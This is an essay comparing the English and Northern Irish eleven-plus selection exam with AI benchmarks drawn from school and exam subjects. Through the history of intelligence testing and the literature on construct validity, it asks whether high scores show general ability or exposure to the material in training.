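# Do AI benchmarks built from taught subjects measure general ability or training exposure? A comparison with the eleven-plus

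## The eleven-plus and AI benchmarks built from school subjects

The eleven-plus is an exam that children in Northern Ireland and parts of England take in their last year of primary school, at age ten or eleven. Grammar schools, which are state secondary schools, use the results to select pupils by academic ability. In the decades after the Second World War, it was used across most of England and Wales. It often included papers in English and arithmetic, which primary schools taught, although many people remember it as a test of inborn intelligence.

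A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do. Several of the best-known benchmarks consist of questions in school and university subjects, and the same subjects fill much of the text on which developers train the models. In both the eleven-plus and these benchmarks, some candidates have met far more of the material than others, yet people often read the scores as evidence of general ability, not just of study.

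### What the eleven-plus decided

The Education Act 1944 extended free education to all state secondary schools in England and Wales and divided those schools into grammar, technical and secondary modern. The eleven-plus determined which type a pupil attended, and the higher scorers went to the grammar schools (Bolton, *Grammar School Statistics*, House of Commons Library, 2017). Northern Ireland introduced selection in 1947.

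The official purpose of the eleven-plus was to find the best school for each child. In *Prof Ged Martin looks back at the Eleven-Plus exam in Havering*, the historian recalls that everybody talked instead of passing and failing, and that children who failed went to secondary moderns to learn woodwork and cookery. He also recalls that some areas had grammar school places for one child in three and others for only one in five, so the same performance could win a place in one town but not in another.

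In England and Wales, grammar schools took just under 38% of state secondary pupils in 1947 and about a quarter by the mid-1960s. Their number peaked at 1,298 in 1964, according to Bolton. In 1965 the government issued a circular encouraging local authorities to adopt comprehensive schools, which take children of all abilities. By 1979 only 261 grammar schools remained, with under 5% of pupils. The last one in Wales closed in 1988.

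The eleven-plus never had a single national paper. According to a 1963 account by the National Foundation for Educational Research, cited in *Selection by ability* (West, Rushworth and colleagues, 2025), most areas used at least one standardised test, usually of verbal reasoning (puzzles about the meanings of words and the relations between them). Many areas also used standardised tests of attainment in English and arithmetic. Martin describes an all-day exam with papers in arithmetic and composition, plus a "mysterious paper" of general knowledge and verbal reasoning.

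### From raw marks to standard scores

Adding up the raw marks from several papers would be unfair if one paper were harder than another, or spread the candidates more widely. Examiners therefore convert each mark to a scale on which the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. (The standard deviation measures how far marks typically lie from their average.) The conversion is:

standard score = 100 + 15 × (raw mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

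CSSE's *11+ Standardisation Report* (2019) gives real values for this calculation. CSSE is the consortium that runs the eleven-plus for selective schools in Essex, and 5,465 children sat its papers for entry in 2020. In English, the average mark was 27.27 and the standard deviation was 8.15. A child with 35 marks was 7.73 marks above the average, or 0.95 of a standard deviation. Multiplying 0.95 by 15 and adding 100 gives a standard score of about 114. In mathematics, the average was 28.12 and the marks were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 12.59, so the same 35 marks gave a standard score of only about 108.

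Children in one school year can differ in age by almost twelve months. Using a statistical test, CSSE found that younger children were at a disadvantage on both papers in 2019. It added about 0.0135 of a point in English and 0.006 in mathematics for each day after 1 September 2008 that a child was born. A child born on the last day of that school year gained nearly five points in English, enough to raise the 114 to 119.

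A standard score gives a child's position among other children but doesn't directly measure how much the child knows. *Standardised Scores 101*, published by CEM, which has set eleven-plus papers, gives the example of a mark of 26 out of 40 on a test with a standard deviation of 6. That mark converts to a standard score of 95 if the average mark is 28, and to 105 if the average is 24. If marks follow a normal distribution, about one candidate in six gets a standard score above 115.

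Schools or local authorities then set a threshold. In Kent, which has many grammar schools, a child received three scores in 2026, for English, mathematics and reasoning, each between 69 and 141. Kent County Council's *Kent Test results* gives the requirement as a total of at least 345, an average of 115 per test, with no score below 111. A child who scored 141 on two tests and 110 on the third would have missed the standard despite a total of 392. If a child falls short, the primary school's headteacher can ask a panel of heads to review the child's work, and the panel can overrule the test.

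### The examination today

England had 163 grammar schools in 2025, with around 5% of secondary pupils. Only 35 local authorities have any, and about 60% of the schools are in 11 of them. West and colleagues looked at the tests that 50 of these schools were using for admission in September 2025. Of the 50, 46 tested mathematics, 38 tested English, 38 tested verbal reasoning, and 30 tested non-verbal reasoning (puzzles with shapes and patterns). Seven schools in ten bought their tests from one company, GL Assessment.

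The mixture varies considerably. Kent tests all four. Kent County Council's *Prepare for the Kent Test* describes computer-marked multiple-choice papers, with 25 minutes for English, 25 for mathematics and about an hour for reasoning, including practice. There is also a writing exercise, which is marked only if a headteacher panel wants to see it. Children in Essex sit only English and mathematics, and CSSE removed a set of "Applied Reasoning" questions from the English paper in September 2024. One Lincolnshire school uses only verbal reasoning tests. A claim about what "the eleven-plus" measures may therefore be true of one county's version but not another's.

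Northern Ireland's transfer test is the one most closely based on taught material. The state stopped running the test in 2008, and two private bodies then ran rival versions. A single test replaced them in 2023, run by the Schools' Entrance Assessment Group (SEAG) outside government control. According to SEAG's *Assessment Guide*, children sit two papers in November, each with 28 questions in English or Irish and 28 in mathematics, to answer in 60 minutes. A short untimed practice section comes first and does not count. The content comes "entirely" from the statutory primary curriculum, and SEAG's *Specification for the 2026 Entrance Assessment* lists it by topic, including semi-colons, similes, irregular past tenses, prime numbers, the angles of a triangle, and the mean and range of a set of data. The test has no reasoning paper like Kent's, though some questions require children to draw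 inferences from a passage or find a pattern in numbers.

Selection matters more in Northern Ireland than in England. Grammar schools had 43% of Northern Ireland's post-primary pupils in 2025/26 (Early, 2026). About 13,000 children take the test each year, roughly half of all children in the final year of primary school.

The modern eleven-plus is optional, and the children who take it are not a representative sample. In the survey, 72% of children from the most affluent families had taken the test, against 36% of those from the least affluent. A study of English grammar school entry, reported in November in Whittaker's *Poorer pupils less likely to even sit the 11-plus* (2026), also found that disadvantaged pupils were far less likely to enter. Where examiners standardise scores on the children who took the test, as CSSE did in 2019, a score of 100 is the average of a self-selected group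 and may be some way above the average for all children that age.

### Language models and benchmark scores

A language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Large language models are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine the predictions. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes their rise to a network design that can use large amounts of computing power at once and to the supply of text on the internet.

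Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of building a model. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next word at each point. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the word that followed slightly more probable. A model can learn chemistry this way without being taught it as a subject, because web text includes encyclopaedia articles, lecture notes, worked homework and discussions of past exam papers, and a network that gets better at predicting such text learns much of what is in it.

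Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. These might be questions paired with good answers, or mathematics problems where a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions and to improve it at particular kinds of work.

To calculate a benchmark score, researchers give the model a fixed set of questions, compare its answers with a key, and report the percentage that match. On a test of 1,319 problems, for example, a model with 1,200 correct answers scores 91%. That score doesn't depend on how other models perform, whereas a child's eleven-plus score depends on how the other candidates do. Because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, the test no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all score in the nineties. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated. Eleven-plus examiners avoid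 this problem by re-centring the scale on each new group of children.

Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were capabilities, so a model that scores highly on a set of mathematics problems counts as able to reason mathematically.

### Where the questions come from

One of the earlier benchmarks built from school science is ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* It has 7,787 multiple-choice questions written for American school tests. (ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is unrelated.) They separated out 2,590 harder questions that two simple programs had both got wrong. One program searched for matching text, and the other counted which words tend to occur together. They argued that these harder questions required knowledge and reasoning rather than lookup,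 and none of the systems they tried did significantly better on them than guessing. Five years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 96.3% on the harder questions, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC has since dropped out of use for the most advanced models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and the later models have no ARC results.

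*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems newly composed by human writers. A typical problem might ask how many apples someone has left after giving away a third of them. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary calculation, and a bright pupil in the middle years of school should manage all of them. Schools teach this arithmetic thoroughly, although the questions were new when they appeared. The makers wanted to find out where models went wrong in reasoning through several steps. GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023, so the leading models have had little room to improve on it for more than three years.

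MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is much wider, with 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had students collect almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions from free sources online. Many were practice questions for examinations, including the test for admission to American graduate schools and the one for a medical licence. The stated aim, which later readers have often overlooked, was to measure the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, although a high score was also said to require problem-solving ability. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-3, the largest model tested, scored 43.9%, and the best score, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned on other sets of questions. GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. When Krakauer fitted a growth curve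 to the best scores over time, it levelled off at 94%. Mistakes in the answer key, which Kearns lists among the common problems of benchmarks, may account for some of the remaining six points.

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) made a larger claim for similar material. It took questions from widely taken official examinations: the Chinese university entrance examination, the American SAT and law school admission tests, qualifying examinations for lawyers, and mathematics competitions. Zhong, Cui and colleagues argued that because these examinations sort people, they are a good way to judge a model's general abilities on tasks that demand human thinking. This is close to the argument for the eleven-plus, applied to machines instead of children. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 95% on the SAT mathematics questions and 92.5% on the English paper of the Chinese examination, which left little room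 for improvement on those two parts.

As models neared top scores on the school-level benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam extended the same approach to expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI asked specialists around the world for the hardest questions in their fields that have a definite, checkable answer, and rejected those that leading models could already answer. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan and colleagues described it as a test at the frontier of academic knowledge, but warned that a high score would not by itself indicate artificial general intelligence. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 used tools and the 2025 models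 did not, but tools probably don't explain the whole rise. The makers have since issued a refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

Leading models have thus largely solved the school-level benchmarks and MMLU, and can answer most of Humanity's Last Exam. This is real progress, but what the models have improved at depends on what the scores measure. Benchmark makers disagree about this even though they use similar questions, with views ranging from knowledge gained in pretraining to general ability.

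### How well benchmark makers define what they measure

The disagreement extends well beyond these five. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They began with about 46,000 articles, narrowed them by keyword and an automatic screen, and had 29 specialists read the remaining articles and answer a standard list of questions about each. They were examining construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how far a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. For GSM8K, they separate the phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (short word problems from school mathematics) and the metric (an exact match with the right number). Anyone who treats a GSM8K score as a measure of reasoning is assuming that success on these word problems reflects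 that reasoning.

That link is often weak. Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, with several rival meanings or no clear meaning. That leaves about four benchmarks in ten with a definition that most of the field would accept. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. About a third compared the models with human performance, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

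The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately well. The review also records only what authors wrote down, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers did not argue that it was. Still, given these numbers, it is hard to be confident that a benchmark's name is a good guide to its contents.

Human examinations and other existing sources supplied questions for 38.2% of the benchmarks. In their review, Bean and colleagues warn that such material is more likely to be in the pretraining text already, and that an exam designed for human candidates can give distorted results when used to test anything else. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A score on it may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles awkward numbers.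 They also note that it can be hard to separate a model's reasoning from its existing knowledge. Where a benchmark requires background knowledge that it isn't meant to measure, they suggest testing that knowledge separately first and adjusting the score.

Few benchmarks come with that adjustment, so readers usually have to guess at it. If a model correctly answers nine in ten questions drawn from school science or from practice papers for a medical licence, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the model could also solve problems unlike any it has met, or whether the result mostly reflects how much of the material was in its training.

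## What the eleven-plus was meant to measure and what its papers tested

Records show that local authorities were already examining children of about eleven in English and arithmetic, to look for promise, when group intelligence tests were still a novelty. Intelligence tests became part of the examination in the 1920s, partly because the papers in taught subjects favoured children whose schools had prepared them. This order of events contradicts a common account in which psychologists designed the eleven-plus as an intelligence test and it later became a test of schooling.

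### An examination in school subjects

The eleven-plus grew out of a competition for free places at fee-charging secondary schools. *Us and Them* (Gillard, 2008) traces the system to the Education Act of 1902. By October 1922, pupils in England and Wales held 129,505 free places, most of them awarded by local education authorities, which ran their own examinations.

The Board of Education's *Psychological Tests of Educable Capacity* (1924) describes these examinations in detail. The Board was then the government department for schools, and it had asked a committee under W. H. Hadow what use state education could make of psychological tests. Under the Board's regulations for 1922, free places went first to the candidates who seemed likely to profit most from secondary school because of their "higher capacity and promise". Examiners could require children under twelve to answer written questions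 only in English and arithmetic. Every authority set papers in those two subjects, and some also set a general paper, often with questions meant to bring out native wit.

Officially, then, the examination was meant to find ability by testing schoolwork. Hadow's committee saw no contradiction in this. Its members thought a well-run examination should test both what candidates had learned and what they could do with it. They contrasted the free place examination with the one taken at about sixteen, which mainly checked whether pupils had reached a set standard in each group of subjects.

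Head teachers and other witnesses told the committee that the free place examination missed some able children, particularly those from remote country schools and from small, understaffed town schools. Larger schools often gave special preparation that these could not. Arithmetic caused the most trouble, because teachers could coach fairly ordinary children in it up to a point. Its marks also spread much more widely than the marks in English. Although both papers carried 100 marks, the wider spread meant that arithmetic often decided who won a place. (The standard scores that examiners use today remove this effect.)

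The committee still thought the examination worked well on the whole. It objected mainly to the shortage of places, which had turned a qualifying examination into a fierce competition. It also thought any system that settled a child's educational future at eleven, whether by examination or psychological test, was "gravely unreliable".

### What the 1924 committee thought intelligence tests measured

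The committee distinguished tests of intelligence from "standardised scholastic tests", which measured attainment in subjects such as reading and arithmetic. It found that psychologists disagreed about what intelligence was. Some regarded it as a few broad faculties, some as an average of many specific abilities, and others as a single factor in all intellectual work. The committee nevertheless concluded that the tests measured "inborn, all-round, intellectual ability", which excluded character and anything a child had been taught.

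A child can answer a question only by using something already learned, so no test can observe inborn ability directly. The committee explained that psychologists inferred it by measuring what a group of children had learned. The children had grown up in similar conditions, with similar chances to learn what the test required, so the psychologists attributed the differences between them to inborn ability.

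The inference fails if the opportunities were not equal. The committee gave the example of children who lived on canal boats, who lacked the common background that the usual tests relied on. It also cited tests written for the American army, on which men had higher average marks than women, but many of the questions concerned things that soldiers were more likely to know about. The committee therefore held that a test was valid only for people who had had a reasonable chance to learn about its contents and had taken an interest in them.

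Even when children have had the same schooling, the differences that remain need not be inborn, because children in one classroom can differ in health, in help at home and in how much they read. The committee listed illness, poor food and lack of interest among the reasons for poor schoolwork, and warned that an intelligence test could also be misleading if some of the children were underfed.

By the same reasoning, an arithmetic paper would also give some indication of how well each child learned if every candidate had received the same teaching. Intelligence tests were claimed to be better only in degree, because they drew on experience that more of the children shared. Witnesses in favour of the tests conceded that the results "necessarily depended to some extent on environment, including schooling". For an AI benchmark drawn from school subjects, the corresponding condition would be that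 the models had met about the same amount of the material in training.

None of the witnesses wanted to replace the papers in English and arithmetic with intelligence tests. The committee agreed, and recommended the tests as "supplements, not substitutes". If a child did badly in the school subjects but well in a group intelligence test, the committee wanted a searching oral examination before a free place was awarded. It also thought the case for intelligence tests would be weaker if examiners wrote better ordinary papers.

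### Cyril Burt and inborn ability

Cyril Burt, psychologist to the London County Council, wrote the committee's chapter on the history of testing. In his evidence, he divided educational capacity into inborn abilities and acquired ones, such as particular knowledge and skills. He considered general intelligence by far the most important inborn ability. He believed that children inherited their inborn abilities and could not be taught them, and that these abilities set a limit on attainment that many children never reached.

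Charles Spearman, who advised the committee, held a similar view. He had found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed the pattern to a general factor. *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008) quotes the transcript of a 1931 meeting on examinations, where Spearman said that training could no more raise a person's general factor than make the person taller.

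Burt's theory also gave examiners a reason to take school marks seriously. Burt held that attainment in every school subject depended on a general capacity, mainly general intelligence, together with special capacities for language, number or handwork. An arithmetic mark would then partly measure general intelligence, though less directly than an intelligence test. Burt wrote tests of both intelligence and attainment, and told the committee that the distinction between inborn and acquired capacities was "mainly theoretical".

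Gillard argues that Burt supplied much of the theory behind the reports of Hadow's committee, and that his influence lasted into the school system that followed the 1944 Act. Gillard, a critic of selection, also records that the committee resisted parts of the theory. In 1926 the committee warned that it was hard to forecast how a child of eleven would develop. It recommended a written examination to decide which type of school a child should attend, with psychological tests for borderline cases and for children whose results didn't match their teachers' estimates. In 1931 it observed that educational backwardness was most common in the poorest areas, and reported a growing belief that earlier investigators had underestimated the effects of environment.

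### Godfrey Thomson and the Northumberland schools

Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education in Newcastle, began testing for a more practical reason. In a 1952 lecture, he recalled that by 1919 many schools in Northumberland had stopped entering candidates for a full secondary education. He had hoped that intelligence tests would find able children in these schools and help uncoached children compete with coached ones. He had worried less about sending the wrong children to secondary school than about "not missing the right ones".

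*Intelligence, Education, and Society* (Deary, Brett and colleagues, 2025) collects this lecture and more than thirty others by Thomson. It presents them partly as a reply to critics of intelligence testing, and Thomson was speaking three decades after the events, when criticism of the tests was growing. But earlier documents support his recollection. In his inaugural lecture at Edinburgh in 1925, Thomson said that the aim was to reduce the handicaps of a poor home, rural isolation or bad teaching. In a memorandum to Hadow's committee, he wrote that schooling affected intelligence tests too, so a child from a poor school or an uncultured home was "still heavily handicapped", but far less so than in a scholarship examination.

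Thomson tested about 3,000 Northumberland children in 1921 and about 14,000 in 1922. The county then adopted a rule that a child who was very good in either the intelligence test or school subjects could enter a secondary school if they were at least average in the other. In 1921, 14 children had won free places on the intelligence test alone. One later died and one did badly, but the other 12 were doing very good work. With so few children and no comparison group, this result can't show that the test was better than the examination at choosing pupils. It does show that the ordinary papers had missed some children who could manage secondary school.

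Thomson, like Burt, believed that some differences in ability were inborn. He told the committee that the tests helped to give inborn ability its due weight. When he retested 11,000 children after a year, about 85% had practically the same intelligence quotient, although one child's had changed by 30 points. He took this as evidence that the quotient is fairly constant. But stable scores don't prove that a trait is inborn, since most children would have spent the year in the same home and school. By 1952 Thomson was calling the relative importance of heredity and environment an unanswered question.

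On other points he differed widely from Burt. He didn't believe in a single faculty of general ability, and doubted the validity of the statistics offered in support of it. He also disliked selection by a single examination, and wanted "a time-exposure rather than a snap-shot", a gradual assessment over the whole of primary school. He told his Edinburgh audience that he preferred the American high school, which took children of all abilities, to the English secondary school.

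Despite these opinions, he belonged to the Eugenics Society and feared that the nation's intelligence was falling because poorer families had more children. But he insisted that this was no reason to deny any child an education.

### The questions themselves

The Board of Education's report includes samples from Thomson's Northumberland Mental Tests. In one part, children crossed out the word that didn't belong in a list such as "charity, kindness, benevolence, revenge, love". In another, they continued a series of numbers such as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243, in which each number is three times the one before. In a third, they put five words in order in their heads and underlined the middle one, which for "general, sergeant, captain, private, corporal" is "sergeant". Other questions were about how people in a family tree were related.

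The last part used an Indian language that few Northumberland children could have known. They saw several sentences with English translations and had to match individual words. "Das gaz napo" meant "Measure ten yards", and "Sirf das baje hai" meant "It is only ten o'clock". The two sentences share only the word "das" and their translations share only "ten", so "das" must mean ten. Almost all the children were equally unprepared for this part, so it was a good test of how they dealt with something new.

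Other items depended more on what a child had already picked up. A child needed to know the names of the shapes to see that "circular" was the odd word among square, oblong, hexagonal and triangular. Having heard of hemp and jute helped a child remove "bran" from a list that also included wool and cotton. A child from a home with few books could be at a disadvantage on such items, as Thomson acknowledged of these tests in general.

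In an arithmetic test of attainment, Burt asked seven-year-olds how many halfpenny stamps a person could buy for ninepence. Answering depended on teaching and a knowledge of coins. But intelligence tests included much the same kind of problem. The American army asked recruits how far they would go if they walked at four miles an hour for three hours. A headmaster in the West Riding of Yorkshire included arithmetical reasoning in a set of eight intelligence tests, alongside analogies and absurdities.

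### The Moray House tests

Thomson moved to Edinburgh in 1925, where he ran the Moray House teacher training college. His team there wrote dozens of tests for educational selection. According to Deary and colleagues, the Moray House tests sold in the millions, and the income paid for staff to improve them and write new ones. Adjusting the scores for children's ages took much of the team's time.

Moray House produced both IQ-type tests and standardised papers in English and arithmetic. Almost every eleven-year-old in Scotland took one of the IQ-type tests, Test No. 12, in a national survey in 1932. It consisted mostly of verbal puzzles, such as opposites, analogies and sorting words into groups, with a few arithmetic questions. An authority that bought Moray House tests could therefore be measuring reasoning, attainment, or both.

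The verbal reasoning paper in the eleven-plus succeeded the group intelligence tests of the 1920s. It resembled little that children did in ordinary lessons, which may be one reason people who sat the examination often remember it as an IQ test.

### Why authorities kept English and arithmetic

The authorities that sent evidence to Hadow's committee used intelligence tests in very different ways:

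| Authority | School subjects | Intelligence tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blackpool, 1922 | A preliminary examination for about 900 children, then English and arithmetic for about half of them, with an oral examination and a head teacher's report | An experiment that did not affect the awards |
| Bradford, 1922 | English and arithmetic, 200 marks in total | 100 marks, which counted only in borderline cases |
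| Leicestershire | English and arithmetic, with an oral examination and a discussion with the head teacher | Visiting teachers could add them to the oral examination |
| Northumberland, early 1920s | English and arithmetic | A very good result could win a place for a child who was at least average in school subjects |

Counting the intelligence test could change many children's results. In Bradford, it would have raised 448 candidates from between a third and a half of the marks to more than half.

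Blackpool's results help explain why authorities hesitated to rely on intelligence tests. Of the 30 children who came top in an intelligence test, 16 were also in the top 30 on the scholarship list. The director of education, A. E. Ikin, then gave four more intelligence tests to 92 of the top 100 scholarship candidates. Burt found correlations of between 0.35 and 0.55 between each of the five tests and the scholarship order, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlations would probably have been higher across the whole age group, because the top scholarship candidates differed less from one another than the whole group did.

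The intelligence tests also gave different rankings. The child who was 20th on the scholarship list came 13th on one of them and 71st on another. Ikin concluded that group tests were not yet good enough to decide scholarships by themselves, but he believed that an intelligence test and an attainment test together would pick out more of the suitable children than either would alone.

Some of the most experienced examiners in Leicestershire gave another reason for testing English and arithmetic. They thought that intelligence tests showed how quickly a child saw the point of a question but missed diligence and staying power. Good work in English and arithmetic usually takes some of both. Secondary schools would also teach these subjects, so the papers sampled the work children would do there as well as indicating their ability. Even officials who cared mainly about promise therefore had good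 reason to consider a child's schoolwork when judging whether the child would benefit from a grammar school.

### Spens, Norwood and the 1944 Act

The official text that comes closest to the common account is the Board of Education's *Spens Report* (1938). The Board's advisory committee, now chaired by William Spens, accepted psychologists' advice that children have an inborn general intelligence, which enters into all their intellectual work and which tests can measure approximately. It also accepted that, with few exceptions, psychologists could predict a child's eventual intellectual level from an early age. It recommended grammar schools for academically able children, technical schools for those with a practical bent, and modern schools for the rest. The committee saw many benefits in teaching all these children in one school but declined to recommend this as a general policy.

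A second committee, under Cyril Norwood, proposed a similar arrangement of separate schools but relied much less on psychology. Its report for the Secondary School Examinations Council, *Curriculum and Examinations in Secondary Schools* (1943), described three kinds of pupil: those who enjoyed learning for its own sake, those drawn to applied science or art, and those who dealt more easily with concrete things than with ideas. The committee wanted to allocate children mainly on primary teachers' judgement, supplemented by intelligence tests and other tests if an authority wished.

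The Education Act 1944 required secondary education to suit children's different ages, abilities and aptitudes. It contained no theory of inborn intelligence and did not prescribe an examination at eleven. It also did not require the division into grammar, technical and modern schools, as Gillard points out in an introduction to the Board of Education's 1938 report, although histories often credit the Act with that division.

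The division was government policy. Officials set it out in the Ministry of Education's *The Nation's Schools* (1945), which the minister, Ellen Wilkinson, withdrew after Labour Party members reacted angrily. The ministry kept the policy under pressure from the same officials, and Wilkinson's pamphlet *The New Secondary Education* (1947), published after her death, restated it.

Local authorities now had to allocate a whole age group to secondary schools, not just award a limited number of free places. *The Construction and Use of Standardised Tests of Intelligence and Attainment* (Pinsent, 1960) notes that the children came from a variety of primary schools. A teacher could rank the pupils in one school but would find it hard to compare its best pupils with the best in another. Standardised papers made that comparison easier. Authorities already had such papers for both attainment and reasoning,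 and most kept using some combination of the two.

### Was the test redesigned in the 1960s?

The eleven-plus had no single national paper, and by 1963 most areas already used a standardised test, usually of verbal reasoning. Northumberland had awarded places using a group intelligence test as early as 1921. It is therefore hard to believe, at least for the country as a whole, the claim in some popular histories that examiners redesigned the eleven-plus in the 1960s to be more like an IQ test, after complaints that its questions favoured middle-class children.

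Some authorities may have dropped or shortened their attainment papers in the 1960s, and such a local change could have started the story. But a paper that one county had used for forty years can't have been a new response to complaints in that decade.

The idea of inborn intelligence greatly influenced selection, as the common account says. Burt defended it, the 1924 committee used it to define what intelligence tests measured, and the Spens committee endorsed it shortly before the system spread to all children. But contrary to that account, nobody designed the examination as a pure IQ test. The examination began with English and arithmetic papers, which officials hoped from the start would find able children, not only well-taught ones. Thomson's tests were added because those papers had missed many able children in Northumberland, and even Thomson did not think his tests removed the effects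 of schooling.

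## General ability, attainment and exposure

Burt, Thomson and their critics often used the same words for different things, and so do writers on AI benchmarks. General ability is whatever lets a person or system do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Attainment, which American writers call achievement, is what the person or system has learned to do by the time of the test. Exposure is how much of the tested material, or similar material, the person or system met before the test.

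Being able to add fractions is an attainment, whether it took the child one lesson or twenty. The lessons are exposure. General ability matters more when the child faces a puzzle unlike anything in those lessons. A test shows only what the child can do on the day, so explaining the result requires other evidence.

### Aptitude and innate potential

*Aptitude and Achievement Tests* (Anastasi, 1984) describes the "achievement quotient", an index from the 1920s that depended on the belief that intelligence tests measured inborn ability. It compared a child's educational age, the age at which an average child does equally well in school subjects, with the child's mental age on an intelligence test. A child with an educational age of nine and a mental age of ten had a quotient of 90 and counted as an underachiever.

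Some children had quotients above 100, so by this reasoning they were performing above their own capacity. Textbook writers blamed unreliable tests or unusual motivation. A simpler explanation is that no two tests are perfectly correlated, so some children will always do better on one than on the other. If a psychologist uses spatial puzzles to predict reading, for example, children who are better with words than with shapes will look like overachievers.

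Anastasi argued that both kinds of test measure developed abilities and differ only in degree. One difference is how precisely a test writer can specify the experience the questions draw on. A geometry test draws on a particular course of study, while the Stanford-Binet intelligence test drew on little more than growing up in twentieth-century America. A broad set of achievement tests also draws on going to school there, but on nothing more specific.

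The other difference is that people usually use achievement tests to record what someone can do now, and aptitude tests to predict how well they will learn something next. But one test can do both, since an arithmetic test is also a good predictor of success in algebra. The eleven-plus arithmetic paper was used in both ways.

Aptitude in this sense is readiness to learn or do a particular thing, and much of it is relevant knowledge. Innate potential would be what a child brings to learning before any experience. Test publishers gradually changed their labels to avoid confusing the two. In October 1982 the "Aptitude Test" of the Graduate Record Examinations, which American universities use for postgraduate admissions, became the "General Test".

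Estimates of how closely intelligence and achievement tests agree depend on which tests are compared. In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley calculated that widely used intelligence and achievement tests overlapped by about 90%. He called it the "jangle fallacy" to assume that two things differ because they have different names. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) cites more recent research in which intelligence and academic achievement shared less than half their variance. The two estimates come from different tests and are nearly a century apart. Even a 90% overlap doesn't show why the scores agree, since able children may learn more and good teaching may improve performance on both kinds of test.

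### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a different division, between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up, such as vocabulary. Thomson's puzzle in an unknown Indian language drew mainly on fluid intelligence. A child relied more on crystallised intelligence to remove "bran" from a list that included wool and cotton.

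According to Lohman (2005), in *Is Ability Separate from Achievement?*, Cattell moved towards treating fluid intelligence as inborn and crystallised intelligence as learned. In 1943 he gave the two equal importance. By 1963 he treated fluid intelligence as something like a person's true, innate intelligence, which produced crystallised abilities when the person invested it in experience.

Lohman rejected the later version, arguing that there was no evidence that biology influences fluid abilities more than crystallised ones, and that crystallised abilities generally do more for the growth of fluid abilities than the reverse. Lohman was writing in a newsletter about the Cognitive Abilities Test, an American school test that critics had attacked for using words and numbers, and so was not neutral. But Anastasi had reached much the same view of developed abilities two decades earlier.

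Several psychologists have arranged tests by novelty, with familiar tasks at the attainment end and unfamiliar ones at the ability end. The order is usually similar to Anastasi's, but it can differ when a test sets new problems in a familiar subject, such as a geometry examination with a proof that no lesson covered. GSM8K also had new problems in a familiar subject when it first appeared.

General ability includes more than fluid intelligence, because doing well across many tasks also requires knowledge. Gignac and Szodorai describe the most widely used model of human abilities, in which fluid reasoning is one of 17 broad abilities. People who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others.

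### Two definitions of intelligence for machines

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai wanted a definition of intelligence that would work for both people and machines. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought. They define artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system, which uses computational algorithms instead. "Maximal" refers to the best a person or system can do, not what they usually do.

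To measure intelligence in this sense, an examiner needs a standardised task that is new to the candidate and has checkable answers. Ideally, the candidate would not know what type of question to expect. Achievement is what someone has gained in a particular field through instruction or practice. Because developers often trained AI systems on test questions or similar ones, Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence for artificial achievement was much stronger than the evidence for artificial intelligence. They suggested that even a general factor in the systems' scores might be better described as "artificial general achievement". They were judging the systems of early 2024, and a later model could meet the definition of intelligence by succeeding at something new to it.

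The requirement of novelty is hard to apply strictly. Children who sit the Kent Test know its format in advance, so the test would fail a strict requirement. Gignac and Szodorai also accept vocabulary tests as measures of intelligence, although nobody can define a word without having learned it. They seem to allow questions that draw on learned material, provided the candidate has not prepared for those questions. On that reading, novelty is a matter of degree, and examiners have to decide how much preparation to allow.

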